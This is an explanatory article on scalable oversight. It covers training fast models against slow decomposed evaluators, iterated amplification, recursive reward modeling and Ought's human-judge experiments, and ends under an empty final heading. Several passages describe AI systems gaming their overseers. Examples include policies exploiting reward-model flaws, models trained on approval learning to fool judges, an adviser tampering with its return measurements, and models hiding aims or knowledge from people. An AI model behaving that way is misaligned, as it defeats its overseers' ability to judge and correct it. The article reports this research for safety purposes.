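# Using slow, decomposed evaluation only to train fast end-to-end AI models

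## How a slow evaluator can train a fast model

Developers train an AI model by giving it a signal that marks some of its outputs as better than others. A few lines of code supply that signal for a game of Go or a sorting program, but no such code exists for a long research report, and a person might need days to grade one properly. Researchers in scalable oversight, a part of AI alignment research (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), look for a usable signal on such tasks. A recurring idea is to break the task into small questions that a person or a modest model can answer reliably. A product that worked through hundreds of these questions for every request would be slow and expensive, so some researchers propose using the procedure only in training, to evaluate the outputs of a fast model that answers in one go.

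### The parts of the arrangement

Suppose a company wants to train a model that takes the question "Which interventions against climate change are most promising?" and returns a forty-page report. This model, which the company will later deploy, is the policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from everything that has happened so far to a probability distribution over the next action. Here, the policy's actions are writing words and running searches. The overseer judges the report and supplies the training signal. It can be a person, a model, or a person working with several models.

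OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) lists the usual sources of a training signal: an algorithm scores the result, a human performs the task for the model to copy, or a human judges the model's attempt. Each is hard to apply to the climate report. No program can score it, few people could write it well, and a judge who reads it through once will notice bad prose and obvious blunders but will probably miss a figure on page 31 that misstates its source.

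In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a report, the overseer gives the report a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the policy's internal weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Writing and scoring one report is an episode. Developers can also train a second network, a reward model, to predict the overseer's judgments and score the episodes the overseer never sees. Leike and colleagues note that the user then doesn't have to give feedback on every interaction.

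Training is end-to-end when the reward depends on the finished report and nobody prescribes how the policy should split up the work. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, the research group Ought contrasts outcome-based systems, which learn from supervision of their final results, with process-based systems, which follow a breakdown of the task that humans understand and whose reasoning steps are supervised directly.

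A policy trained end-to-end may still write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. These steps resemble a decomposition, but the policy chose them and perhaps nobody checked them. An overseer can choose to grade them. OpenAI's *improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compared feedback on the final result with feedback on each step, using a standard set of mathematics problems. Step-level feedback led to significantly better performance, even when measured only by final results. Mathematical steps are easier to grade than many others because a grader can often tell whether one line follows from the last. A step like "now look for stronger evidence on food waste" is harder to mark right or wrong.

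The overseer splits up its evaluation using a decomposition tree. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) gives a similar example, in which the task of writing a report on climate interventions splits into a request for a list of the most promising ones, which splits again into questions such as how effective it is to reduce food waste. That tree is for writing a report, but an overseer can use a similar one to evaluate a finished report. The top question, "Is this a good answer?", splits into "Does the ranking follow from the evidence?", "Is anything important missing?" and "Are the figures right?" The question about figures splits into one question per figure, and each of those splits into questions like "Does the cited study contain this number?" and "Does the number refer to the same country and year?" Someone who has never seen the rest of the report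 can answer those last questions in a few minutes. Whoever judges a larger question sees the answers to the smaller ones beneath it, and the judgment at the top becomes the reward.

An overseer that works this way is a decomposed overseer. Leike and colleagues warn that it must split the evaluation exhaustively, since the policy may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. If no branch of the tree checks for contrary studies, a report that omits them loses no reward and may well read better.

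Distillation means training a fast model to reproduce a slower system's output or to earn high ratings from that system. According to *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, the distilled model must run much faster than the original, be only slightly less competent, and still be honest if the original was honest. *System-1.5 Reasoning* (2025) describes a model trained to compress written step-by-step reasoning into shortcuts inside the network. On reasoning tests that included grade-school arithmetic problems, it performed about as well as a model trained to write its steps out, ran more than twenty times faster and generated 91% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). But distillation works only where there is a shortcut to learn. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* gives the example of an unlimited tree of helpers, which could play perfect chess by searching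 every line of play. A fast model trained on the tree could not do the same.

### Where the decomposition can sit

The company could put the tree in the deployed system itself. The system would split a customer's question into pieces, have a model handle each one, and use further calls to assemble the report. Wu and colleagues built a system of this kind for summarizing novels. In both training and use, their model summarized short passages, then summarized the summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book. The tree made human feedback affordable. They estimated that asking people to write or judge summaries of entire books without it would have cost over fifty times as much per data point. The tree also let a reader trace an isolated fact in the summary back to the original text. The results were mixed. About 5% of the book summaries matched human quality, but many left out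 important details or missed the broader context, as one might expect when no single step sees the whole book.

Alternatively, the tree can produce training answers. The company runs the slow system on a stock of questions, collects the reports, and trains the fast model to write such reports directly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines one version, imitative amplification, using Amp(M), the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Imitative amplification trains M to imitate Amp(M), then repeats the step with the improved M. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which introduced iterated amplification, treats the tree as scaffolding to be discarded after training, and the trained model may solve the problem in a completely different way.

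Or the tree can evaluate finished answers. The policy writes its report however it likes, and the tree runs only on the judge's side. Leike and colleagues sketch this for an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper: a second agent helps the user by reviewing whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the paper is clear, novel and faithful to its results. (They call the general scheme recursive reward modeling.)

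Training a policy to imitate the tree's reports and training it on the tree's grades both give the customer a fast model with no tree inside. Imitation does little to make the policy write better reports than the tree could. Training on grades can lead the policy to reports that the tree could never have produced, as long as the tree can recognize them as good, but it can also lead to reports that the tree wrongly rates as good.

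### What the place does to the bill

Let c be the cost of running the policy on one query. Judging one episode with the decomposed overseer costs K times as much, or Kc. The overseer judges T episodes in the course of training, and the finished policy then answers N queries. The whole oversight bill is KcT. Spread over the deployed queries it adds KcT/N to each, so that

cost per query = c + KcT/N = c(1 + KT/N).

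Suppose judging a report costs K = 100 times as much as writing one, the company judges T = one million reports for training, and the trained model answers N = ten billion queries. Oversight then adds KT/N, or 1%, to the cost of answering customers. If a report costs ten cents to write and ten dollars to judge, the company spends $10 million on judging and $1 billion on answering customers. Running a hundredfold decomposition on every query would instead cost $100 billion.

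| Where the decomposition sits | Cost per deployed query | In the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| In the deployed system | Kc | 100c |
| In the production of training answers | c + KcT/N | 1.01c |
| In the evaluation of finished answers | c + KcT/N | 1.01c |

The table assumes that the tree costs the same Kc wherever it runs. In the middle row, T is the number of answers the tree writes. The table leaves out the ordinary costs of training, which a developer without a tree would also have.

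The underlying idea predates current language models. *human in the counterfactual loop* observes that many similar systems can share the data from consulting a human overseer, which may make the cost per system very low. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) splits an AI system's lifetime computation into training and deployment. It roughly estimates that deployment uses more computation than the initial training once the model has generated more tokens for its users than it was trained on. For a model past that point, computation moved from deployment to training becomes a very small share of the lifetime total.

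The measured overhead of a tree can be much smaller than a factor of 100. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) tests a system in which a planner splits each task among several worker models. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the best single agent scored 39.2 and used 1,859 tokens. When that agent refined its answer three times, it scored 42.4 and used 14,106 tokens. The decomposed system scored 51.5 on a similar budget. This is a real improvement for seven or eight times as many tokens as the single agent's first answer, but the benchmark tasks are nothing like a forty-page report. The improvement also varies by model. *WybeCoder* (2026) tests writing programs together with proofs of their correctness. Splitting the work into subgoals clearly beat a single agent working in sequence with Gemini 3, but the single agent did better with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. A company that deploys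 the tree has to run the extra computation on every query, whether or not the tree helps that year's model.

The 1% figure depends heavily on N. Oversight doubles the cost of each query when N equals KT, here 100 million queries. A specialist model that answers only ten million queries before it is replaced would cost eleven times as much per query as the bare policy. That is still far below a hundredfold, but it is well short of competitive, meaning close enough in cost and ability to the best unconstrained system that developers would choose it. Leike and colleagues similarly require an alignment method to be economical. Frequent retraining also raises the cost per query, unless the company can reuse old judgments, because N counts only the queries that one trained version answers. K also tends to rise as the work gets longer.

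Reusing training answers can reduce the computation needed. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues on small algorithmic puzzles, producing one training answer took between three and ten calls to each of two models. Because they trained on each answer about ten times, the total computation only roughly doubled. Where the overseer includes busy experts, T may be the limiting factor. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* urges researchers to consider cases where people can make a few good judgments, but only slowly and at great expense. People then can't judge a million episodes, so a reward model has to generalize from a small number of judgments to the rest.

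The formula also measures only computation, not waiting time. If the policy learns in a thousand successive rounds, and the overseer needs an hour for each even with all its judgments running in parallel, training spends a thousand hours, about six weeks, waiting for rewards. Having more customers later does not shorten this delay.

### What has to be true for the bargain to hold

A training signal is useful only if the overseer ranks good reports above bad ones, including the odd reports that a policy comes to write after long training against that same overseer. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The score from the reward model kept climbing while the true game score collapsed. A report writer could similarly learn to write reports in which every citation exists and every figure matches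 its source, but the conclusion rests on a careful choice of favorable studies. Spreading the compute for a million judgments over ten billion queries does not make those judgments more accurate.

The policy must also learn the behavior that the overseer rewards. Leike and colleagues call a failure to do so a reward-result gap, in which the agent behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one it received. The reward may have been too sparse, the agent may have explored too little, or its inputs may have changed since training. For example, one report-writing model might always check its sources, while another checks them only on topics like those in its training set. Both earn the same reward in training, but they behave differently on the first unfamiliar question from a customer, when the evaluation tree that could expose the difference is no longer running.

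One partial remedy is to keep judging answers after deployment. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes that the overseer label a random subset of real cases, chosen only after the system has answered and in a way the system cannot predict. The cases used for training then don't differ noticeably from the rest, so good behavior on them should carry over. With K = 100, judging one query in ten thousand adds the same 1% overhead. This protects well against common faults but poorly against rare, disastrous ones, because the customer will most likely receive the disastrous report before anyone judges a report like it.

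Some researchers think these conditions can be met and would use decomposition only in the overseer. Others want the deployed system itself to reason in checked steps. Still others doubt that any overseer can keep up with a stronger policy.

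## The case for decomposing only in the overseer

Researchers who would keep decomposition out of the deployed model argue that splitting a hard question into pieces makes an answer easier to judge but can be a clumsy way to find one. Christiano and colleagues point out that solving the parts of an interesting problem separately may take far more work than looking at the whole. Someone who has read a thousand climate studies may notice at once that a ranking depends on one outdated cost estimate. A team whose members each see a single paragraph might also notice this, but only after exchanging many notes. On this view, the developer should use decomposition to evaluate answers during training and leave the policy free to learn the expert's shortcut.

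### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification starts with a human expert, H, and an untrained model, X, which will become the policy. H and several copies of X together form a slow system called Amplify(X). Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. H might first ask which design serves passengers better. A copy of X answers, and H then asks which design costs less and what could go wrong with each. After a fixed number of rounds, H writes a final answer. This requires weighing cost against convenience, which is partly a value judgment, and H has no outside score to go by. The researchers hope that X will pick up H's values from the way H combines the answers.

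Asking a person to do this for every training question would cost too much, so the researchers train a second model, H', to play H's part. H' has to learn only which subquestions to ask and how to combine the answers. It should therefore need far fewer examples than a model that learns the whole task. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the researchers save the full transcripts.
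2. H' learns to predict H's decisions in those transcripts.
3. H' answers many more questions with X's help, and the researchers save only each question and its final answer.
4. X learns to produce those final answers straight from the questions.

At first X answers at random and doesn't help H. But H can answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to imitate those answers. H can then use X's answers to build answers to slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. Amplify(X) stays slightly more capable than X, which keeps learning to imitate it.

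In the fourth process, X never sees how H' split the question, so Christiano and colleagues can discard the decomposition as an artifact of training, and X may learn heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who co-founded Ought, adds that X couldn't imitate the individual steps anyway, because the full tree would probably be exponentially large. If every question splits into five and the splitting goes ten levels deep, the bottom level alone has nearly ten million questions. Training never has to build that tree, because each round splits a question only once. X then answers the pieces without splitting them further, using what it learned in earlier rounds.

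Paul Christiano had already compared the scheme to a Go program in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). AlphaGo Zero picks each move with 1,600 steps of search, guided by a network that suggests promising moves. The network is then trained to predict the search's choices, so it can suggest good moves without searching. A better network makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats. The search corresponds to H working with copies of X, and the network to X. The comparison supports the claim that a fast model can absorb much of what a slow procedure finds. It gives weaker support to the claim that the result will be what people want. Every game of Go ends with a winner, however badly both sides play, which ties the network's judgments to the rules. Amplification has no such outside check and depends entirely on H's decisions about what to ask and how to combine the answers.

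### Five puzzles

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of algorithmic puzzle. X had to apply a shuffle of 64 items many times, work out a variable's value from a chain of 64 assignments, and find the distance between two points in a network. It also had to find which labeled group a point belonged to, and sum a function over every six-bit string that matched a pattern.

The shuffle shows how the decomposition worked. Write σ(x) for the place where item x lands after one shuffle, and suppose the question is where x lands after thirteen, or σ¹³(x). The rule halves the number of shuffles and adds one more if the number is odd:

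σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))).

H asks X where x lands after six shuffles, asks X where that item lands after six more, and looks up the last shuffle directly. Applying this rule repeatedly until only direct lookups remain takes thirteen lookups, which is no better than shuffling thirteen times. None of the five decompositions was an efficient way to solve the puzzle. They were useful only for producing training answers, and the trained X then answered without them.

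For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model by ordinary supervised learning on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. It took somewhat more training steps and roughly twice the computation per question, but needed far less outside help. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used none and called on H between 6,000 times (for the chains of assignments) and 24,000 times (for distances in a network).

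This is the best experimental evidence for the arrangement because it concerns expert time, which is often the scarcest input. If each call or answer took an expert ten minutes, 24,000 calls would take about two working years, while ten million answers would take more than eight hundred. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more decompositions than these puzzles did, but still expect learning to decompose a task to require much less human input than learning the task from labels.

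The experiments also show that errors on shallower questions carry over to deeper ones. Amplify(X) was slightly less accurate on questions of one depth than X was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. If X is right 95% of the time and H needs two independent answers from it, both will be right only about 90% of the time. In the puzzles, further training kept improving accuracy on the shallower questions, so the errors didn't accumulate. A real task may not have such clean subquestions to practice on.

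The researchers list several simplifications. The most serious is that H was a short hand-written program in all five tasks, so the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn their messy decompositions. The puzzles also had answers that a computer could check, whereas the method is meant for tasks without such answers. And the training questions already covered the subquestions that H would ask. A developer training a climate-report writer would have to arrange this by including questions such as "Does this estimate count methane?" among the requests for whole reports.

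For real tasks, the case then rests on the fairly modest assumption that H and several copies of X together do better than one copy of X, by any margin. If ten copies do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from their answers. Christiano and colleagues point to human organizations, which often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives that copies of X would not have. The analogy is reasonable for work that people already divide among themselves, such as transit planning. It gives less reason to think that a person can keep coordinating copies of X usefully once each copy knows far more than the person does.

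### Why copying gives way to reward

In these experiments X learned by copying the answers of Amplify(X). A perfect copy would do only what the original would have done, but copying can go wrong when the learner is unable to match the original. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a post from Christiano's blog on AI control, gives an example. A person stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. In the other 5%, the pile collapses. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the same blocks, but it can let the pile collapse just as the person does. The robot never matches the person by stacking slowly, but it matches 5% of the time if it always fails. Training that maximizes the match will therefore teach the robot to fail every time.

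A more sophisticated measure of similarity doesn't help. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one pattern of behavior is from another, adds up

r log(r/h)

over all the possible behaviors, where r is how often the robot does something and h is how often the person does it. A robot that always fails scores log(1/0.05), or about 3. For a robot that sometimes stacks slowly, h is zero for a behavior it actually shows, and the divergence is infinite. A reward for a standing tower, by contrast, favors slow stacking, which no human demonstration would have contained.

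In amplification, X always learns from Amplify(X), which is meant to be more capable than X. Suppose Amplify(X) writes a climate report after checking two hundred figures, which X can't do in one pass. If X learns by copying, it may learn the parts it can copy, such as the layout, the confident tone and figures of about the right size. A grader who checked the figures would prefer a shorter report with correct ones. Copying an expert exactly can be harder than doing the expert's task, and a near copy may lose what made the original good. Looking back on an earlier talk about amplification, Stuhlmüller wrote that he would now describe the training step as reinforcement learning. Imitation is easier to explain, but he thought reinforcement learning would probably be necessary to stay competitive.

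*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* analyzes what each kind of training would produce if it worked perfectly. Imitation would produce a model that answers as an enormous tree of people would, with each person consulting others. If some problems need a flash of insight that no chain of small human steps can reproduce, the model will fail at them too. A model that learns from approval does not have this limit. That matters a great deal commercially, because other developers will train their models on results, without limiting them to what a tree of people could write.

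*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* also warns that approval directly rewards a model for fooling the human judge. A bad idea that fails at once does little harm because someone will notice, but one that takes years to fail could make the training look successful for a long time. Approval is also harder to reason about than imitation: the ideal tree for imitation contains only people, while the one for approval alternates people with models, each model trying to win the approval of a person who consults an older model.

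Someone who prefers imitation can add that it does little to push a model toward finding flaws in the overseer, while reinforcement learning tends to find any flaw that raises the reward. The usual reply is that imitation only delays the problem. H might sensibly ask X for three candidate solutions and pick the one that looks best, and a candidate that exploits a weakness in H's judgment could then win. A competitive system has to search through options like this somewhere. The two methods still differ in degree, because H can adapt a search to the case at hand and stop after three candidates, whereas a training algorithm may try millions. One compromise trains the policy on rewards but penalizes it for drifting far from a version trained by imitation. This limits the search for flaws, but it also somewhat limits the search for better answers.

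### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues' recursive reward modeling drops imitation and decomposes only the evaluation. The user first trains an agent, A₁, on a task simple enough to judge unaided. A₁ then helps the user judge a second agent, A₂, on a harder task. A₂ helps judge A₃, and so on. At each level, a reward model learns from the user's assisted judgments, and the next agent trains against it.

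One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every reward would take the user far too long, so assistant agents summarize the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and comment on the prose. Each of these jobs is narrower than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it, so the user can train the assistants first. The assistants don't write any of the novel, so the writing agent can plan all of it at once or start from the last chapter. The user doesn't need to know which early scene made the ending work, because the training algorithm handles credit assignment, the reinforcement learning term for working out which earlier choices led to a good result.

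All of this assumes that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. But Leike and colleagues note that judging a yes-or-no answer may be as hard as answering the question. They expect the advantage to return when the agent must also explain its answer, since checking an explanation is usually easier than thinking of one.

They also describe the scheme in terms of logic. Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but anyone can check a proposed route quickly. If x is a proposed solution and φ(x) means "x passes the check," solving the problem means showing that ∃x φ(x), or "there is an x that passes." Reward modeling with an unaided user has this form.

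Now give the user an assistant. The policy proposes a plan x, and the assistant proposes a criticism y, the largest weakness it can find. The user decides whether y really is a weakness and how serious it is, and then passes or fails the plan. Write φ(x, y) for "plan x passes in light of criticism y." The policy wins if φ(x, y) is true, and the assistant wins if it is false. A perfect assistant would find a fatal criticism whenever one existed, so a plan can win only if φ(x, y) holds for every possible y. The policy has to find such a plan, and it can do so exactly when

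∃x ∀y φ(x, y),

that is, when there is a plan x such that for every criticism y the plan passes.

The user checks only the criticism the assistant raises, rather than every possible one. In the climate example, the assistant might say that the report omits the largest study of food waste. The user then only has to confirm that the study exists, that the report leaves it out, and that it would change the ranking. This might take ten minutes, whereas finding the omission might have taken a week. Another agent could help judge whether the criticism is fair, which adds another "there is" to the formula. Leike and colleagues note that a finite number of these alternations can express nearly every statement mathematicians care about, which they take as a sign that the scheme could cover a very wide range of tasks. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) builds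 on a similar idea, that people who can't judge an answer may still be able to judge a critique of it, or a critique of that critique.

The formula assumes perfect players. A trained assistant finds only the criticisms it has learned to find, so "for every criticism" becomes "for every criticism this assistant can come up with." The user may also approve a plan despite a sound but difficult criticism, or reject one because of a criticism that merely sounds damaging. The formula describes what the scheme could achieve with ideal training, but it doesn't predict how close real training will come.

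Leike and colleagues hope to argue by mathematical induction. If the first agent is aligned, and each aligned agent helps to produce an aligned successor, then all of them are aligned. The argument fails if small errors in one agent's help lead to larger errors in the next agent, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether that happens. They suggest using several assistants together, or training assistants to look for one another's mistakes. They also say the greatest weakness of the approach may be that agents exploit flaws in the reward model.

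Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) keeps the central idea but calls it amplified oversight. A system with superhuman abilities will choose some outputs for reasons that people wouldn't understand by default, so the overseer uses the AI system itself to make those reasons understandable. The plan generally keeps people involved in oversight but doesn't specify how.

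### Ought's experiments with human judges

Ought tested whether decomposed evaluation works when people do all the jobs. Its early experiments decomposed the task itself, but in March 2019 it switched to decomposing the evaluation, which it calls factored evaluation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains the change. If experts or end-to-end models can already produce good answers, an overseer should use them directly rather than rebuild their abilities out of small steps. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with Sudoku. The trees for decomposing whole tasks had grown extremely large. Finally, a demonstration isn't enough to train a model that can't copy it exactly, because the developer also needs to know which of the model's imperfect attempts is better, and an evaluation shows this directly.

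In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, which was less than the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to pass off a plausible wrong one. Neither could lie about quotations. The judge could ask up to six questions, and a different judge answered each one by choosing between two expert answers in the same way. Judges at the lowest level had to choose without asking further questions.

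This did not yet work reliably. Ought had expected good questioning strategies to emerge through play, but many that players tried suited only the rules of this game. Even skilled participants made mistakes, so several people had to do each piece of work. The trees also grew large again. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never produced an answer to the top-level question. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, much as opponents in a debate pick out the point they disagree on.

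A second experiment was simpler and easier to measure. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim using subclaims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. At depth 0 the judges saw only the claim, at depth 1 they saw quotations for and against it, and at depth 2 the argument also had subclaims.

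| Depth of the argument | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| 1 | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Judges who saw only one step each could therefore catch a fair number of false claims, which they couldn't do from the claim alone. But Ought chose the cutoffs after seeing the data, separately for each depth. The best setting for depth 2 in effect rejected an argument if almost any judge gave any step less than a 23% chance. With a more ordinary setting, only 60% of the accepted claims were true and overall accuracy fell to 59%. The experiment also didn't establish that depth 2 was better than depth 1, although the approach depends on deeper trees being able to handle harder questions.

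Requiring every step to pass makes it harder for longer arguments to be accepted, even when they are sound. The depth-2 arguments had 4.2 steps on average, and the procedure accepted 42% of the true ones. Judges who independently passed each sound step 81% of the time would produce about that acceptance rate. At the same rate, an argument with twenty sound steps would be accepted less than 2% of the time. A forty-page report needs far more than twenty checks, so its judges would have to be much more reliable, or the overseer would need a less strict way to combine their judgments.

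Mistakenly accepting false claims matters more for training, because a policy can learn to repeat claims of that kind. Ought examined nine false claims that the procedure had accepted under the more ordinary setting. In eight of them, judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. Another common pattern was a short quotation that strongly supported a false claim unless it was read with the rest of the review. For example, one claim said that a film was about high-school activists, and quotations calling the characters "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review, and no quotation short enough to use as a rebuttal could convey it. A policy trained against such judges could learn to write false claims that individual quotations seem to support. Ought did not test this, since no model was trained on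 the judgments. Another limitation is that Ought's own employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote both the claims and the arguments.

Later results from AI-assisted evaluation are mixed as well. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites work on CriticGPT, a model that criticizes other models' answers. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but a person working with it did no better than the model alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2026), in which delegating subtasks helped on factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks captured what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. An overseer of climate reports could probably use a tree to check figures against their sources, but it would need some other way to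 notice that a report full of correct figures was written to mislead.

Ought did not go on to use factored evaluation to train a model. It finished the experiments at the end of 2019 and, as it reported in October 2020, went on to build Elicit, which was at first a tool for forecasters. Stuhlmüller later described Elicit as a bet on doing the task itself in subtasks that people can understand, with language models in place of human participants.

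## The case for keeping decomposition in the deployed system

Elicit was based on a view of alignment that conflicts with discarding the decomposition after training. In a 2018 talk for Ought, Stuhlmüller argued that alignment depends on how a system makes its decisions and what it is trying to do, while end-to-end training rewards only how well the decisions turn out. Two report-writing models can therefore earn the same reward in training even though only one of them would check its sources on an unfamiliar topic.

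Stuhlmüller's alternative was internal supervision, in which people supervise the reasoning as well as the answer. A bad outcome could then happen only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. He called this far from a guarantee, and steps that look sensible can add up to a bad plan, but he thought it was a much better starting point.

### Supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and his colleague Jungwon Byun developed this into a general position in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They observed that people trust some things because similar things have worked before, and other things because they understand how those things were made. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding it. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems for the same reason. To judge whether iron supplements would help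 someone, a system might search for studies, discard any that weren't randomized trials on similar people, and summarize the rest. Anyone who doubted the answer could look up why the system had left out a particular study.

Ought (2022) also describes an AI adviser on business decisions. Developers could train it on returns, so that it learns to choose whatever looks good in hindsight, or train it to choose what looks good to a supervisor in advance, after a thorough evaluation with AI tools. The second method works for thirty-year plans, whose returns would take too long to arrive. It also gives the adviser no reason to tamper with the measurement of returns. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect a capable enough system trained on returns to do this eventually if tampering is easier than succeeding.

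An overseer can use a tree to grade plans in advance, so neither advantage requires one in the deployed product. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue for decomposing the product itself because developers would understand each component's role and little of the computation would be unreadable. They think a model is most likely to have hidden aims if it can keep extensive knowledge from people, as if it had developed a branch of science they couldn't follow. A component that reads three paragraphs and answers yes or no could hide much less.

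Such a product could also run much faster than a full tree. In one of Ought's examples, a search engine splits "Is this result trustworthy?" into questions such as whether the author is an expert in the field, and developers train a small, fast network to answer each one. The developers distill each branch separately, and people can still read what passes between the branches.

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano made a similar case for language model agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly and pass readable text between the calls. He argued that such an agent should avoid subplans people would find unacceptable, because it takes only steps that a person who understood the goal would rate highly. By making many calls, an agent can also reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. Christiano considers this safer because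 he thinks the risk of a model deceiving its trainers depends on the complexity of whatever they optimize end to end. One reader objected that if a second model scores the agent's proposed steps, and developers tune the agent for a high acceptance rate, the agent may learn to exploit the scorer, which would make approval less meaningful even though the steps would still be readable.

### The price of legibility

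In August 2022 the AI safety researcher Tamera Lanham proposed externalized reasoning oversight, in which people oversee a language model through the reasoning it writes out. Ought replied that this was close to its own approach and set a demanding standard for it. The written reasoning should be clear enough for people to follow and include every important step. It should also produce the conclusion, rather than justify an answer the model had already reached. The results should be at least as good as those of end-to-end systems.

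Lanham's proposal left open whether developers could optimize the whole chain of reasoning end to end. Ought wanted to avoid that, and to enforce completeness by giving each step only a small part of the context. If the component that judges food waste receives three passages and nothing else, its answer can't depend on a remark elsewhere in the report. (It can still depend on what the model learned in training, which no division of the context will remove.)

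Hiding context makes some work much harder. Stuhlmüller's 2018 talk gives the example of a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has solved dozens of easier problems and picked up concepts and hunches. People who each see one piece for fifteen minutes would have to write all of that down and pass it on, and Stuhlmüller wasn't sure how they could.

The standard objection is that requiring a system to stay legible makes it less competitive. Stuhlmüller and Byun largely concede this. A developer can start with a meaningful decomposition, then adjust all the components together to improve some measure of the overall result. The result gets better by that measure, but soon nobody can interpret the components separately. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, which end-to-end systems later replaced. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped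 that an advanced process-based system might resist this pressure by having an evaluator reject any change that made a component's role less clear. A commenter asked why the people maintaining the system would adopt such a rule when they could get better results without it. The commenter thought cost was more likely to keep systems decomposed, because a robot maker, for example, can buy general-purpose vision and movement networks more cheaply than it can train a single network for its own robot arm.

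Another commenter doubted that readable systems are safer. Someone who knows what outcome a model was optimized for, and in what environment, may find its failures easier to predict than those of an equally capable program with thousands of readable lines. On this view, people should spend their limited time specifying the outcome well, which is close to the case for decomposing only in the overseer.

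In the discussion of Lanham's proposal, one participant accepted that larger end-to-end models would eventually outperform decomposed systems, but suggested that an AI system might still transform the world while working only in domains where reasoning is easy to write out. A controller for a nuclear fusion reactor would perform much worse if it had to explain every adjustment in English. Writing out the reasoning does much less harm in mathematics and programming, and, thanks to the internet and remote work, in much of the rest of the economy.

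The problem with this reply is that a proof is legible however the prover found it. A proof checker can accept or reject the proof without access to the reasoning that led to it, and a test suite can do roughly the same for a program. Legible domains are therefore among the easiest places to train a model on results alone. Because the product can be checked, there is less commercial reason to make the process checkable too.

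### The 2023 exchange

In the comments on Christiano's 2023 post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed its picture of how AI would develop. He saw little sign that models were composing humanlike steps. He said that AutoGPT, a well-known early agent, did not really work, and that a coding model seemed to solve most problems in one go, in a way that looked alien to him as a programmer. He knew of no task, except contrived ones, where handing subproblems to separate processes beat a well-written prompt. When another participant cited Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft using several distinct components, Habryka agreed that it was a good example. But he guessed that a company like OpenAI would get most of the same benefit from reinforcement learning, with much simpler scaffolding around the model.

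Christiano thought AI was heading strongly toward systems that imitate human cognitive steps and combine them. He guessed that end-to-end optimization would make "at most marginal differences in efficacy (probably smaller than RLHF)", where RLHF is training on human ratings of a model's answers. Habryka was "not super confident", but guessed that developers would do more end-to-end optimization and that it would make a big difference.

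Christiano made three further predictions. He expected the gap between a model's immediate answers and what it could do with written reasoning, tools and decomposition to keep growing. He gave "a 50% chance" that decomposition that hides context from each part would bring an obvious improvement, comparable to that from chain of thought. He also expected models trained end-to-end on task performance to keep using "superficially human-comprehensible reasoning steps", splitting tasks into pieces that people understand, and using tools through human interfaces. Habryka, who gave no probabilities, expected written reasoning to become a less faithful record as models improved, and equivalent reasoning inside the network to replace it.

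### What the reasoning models showed

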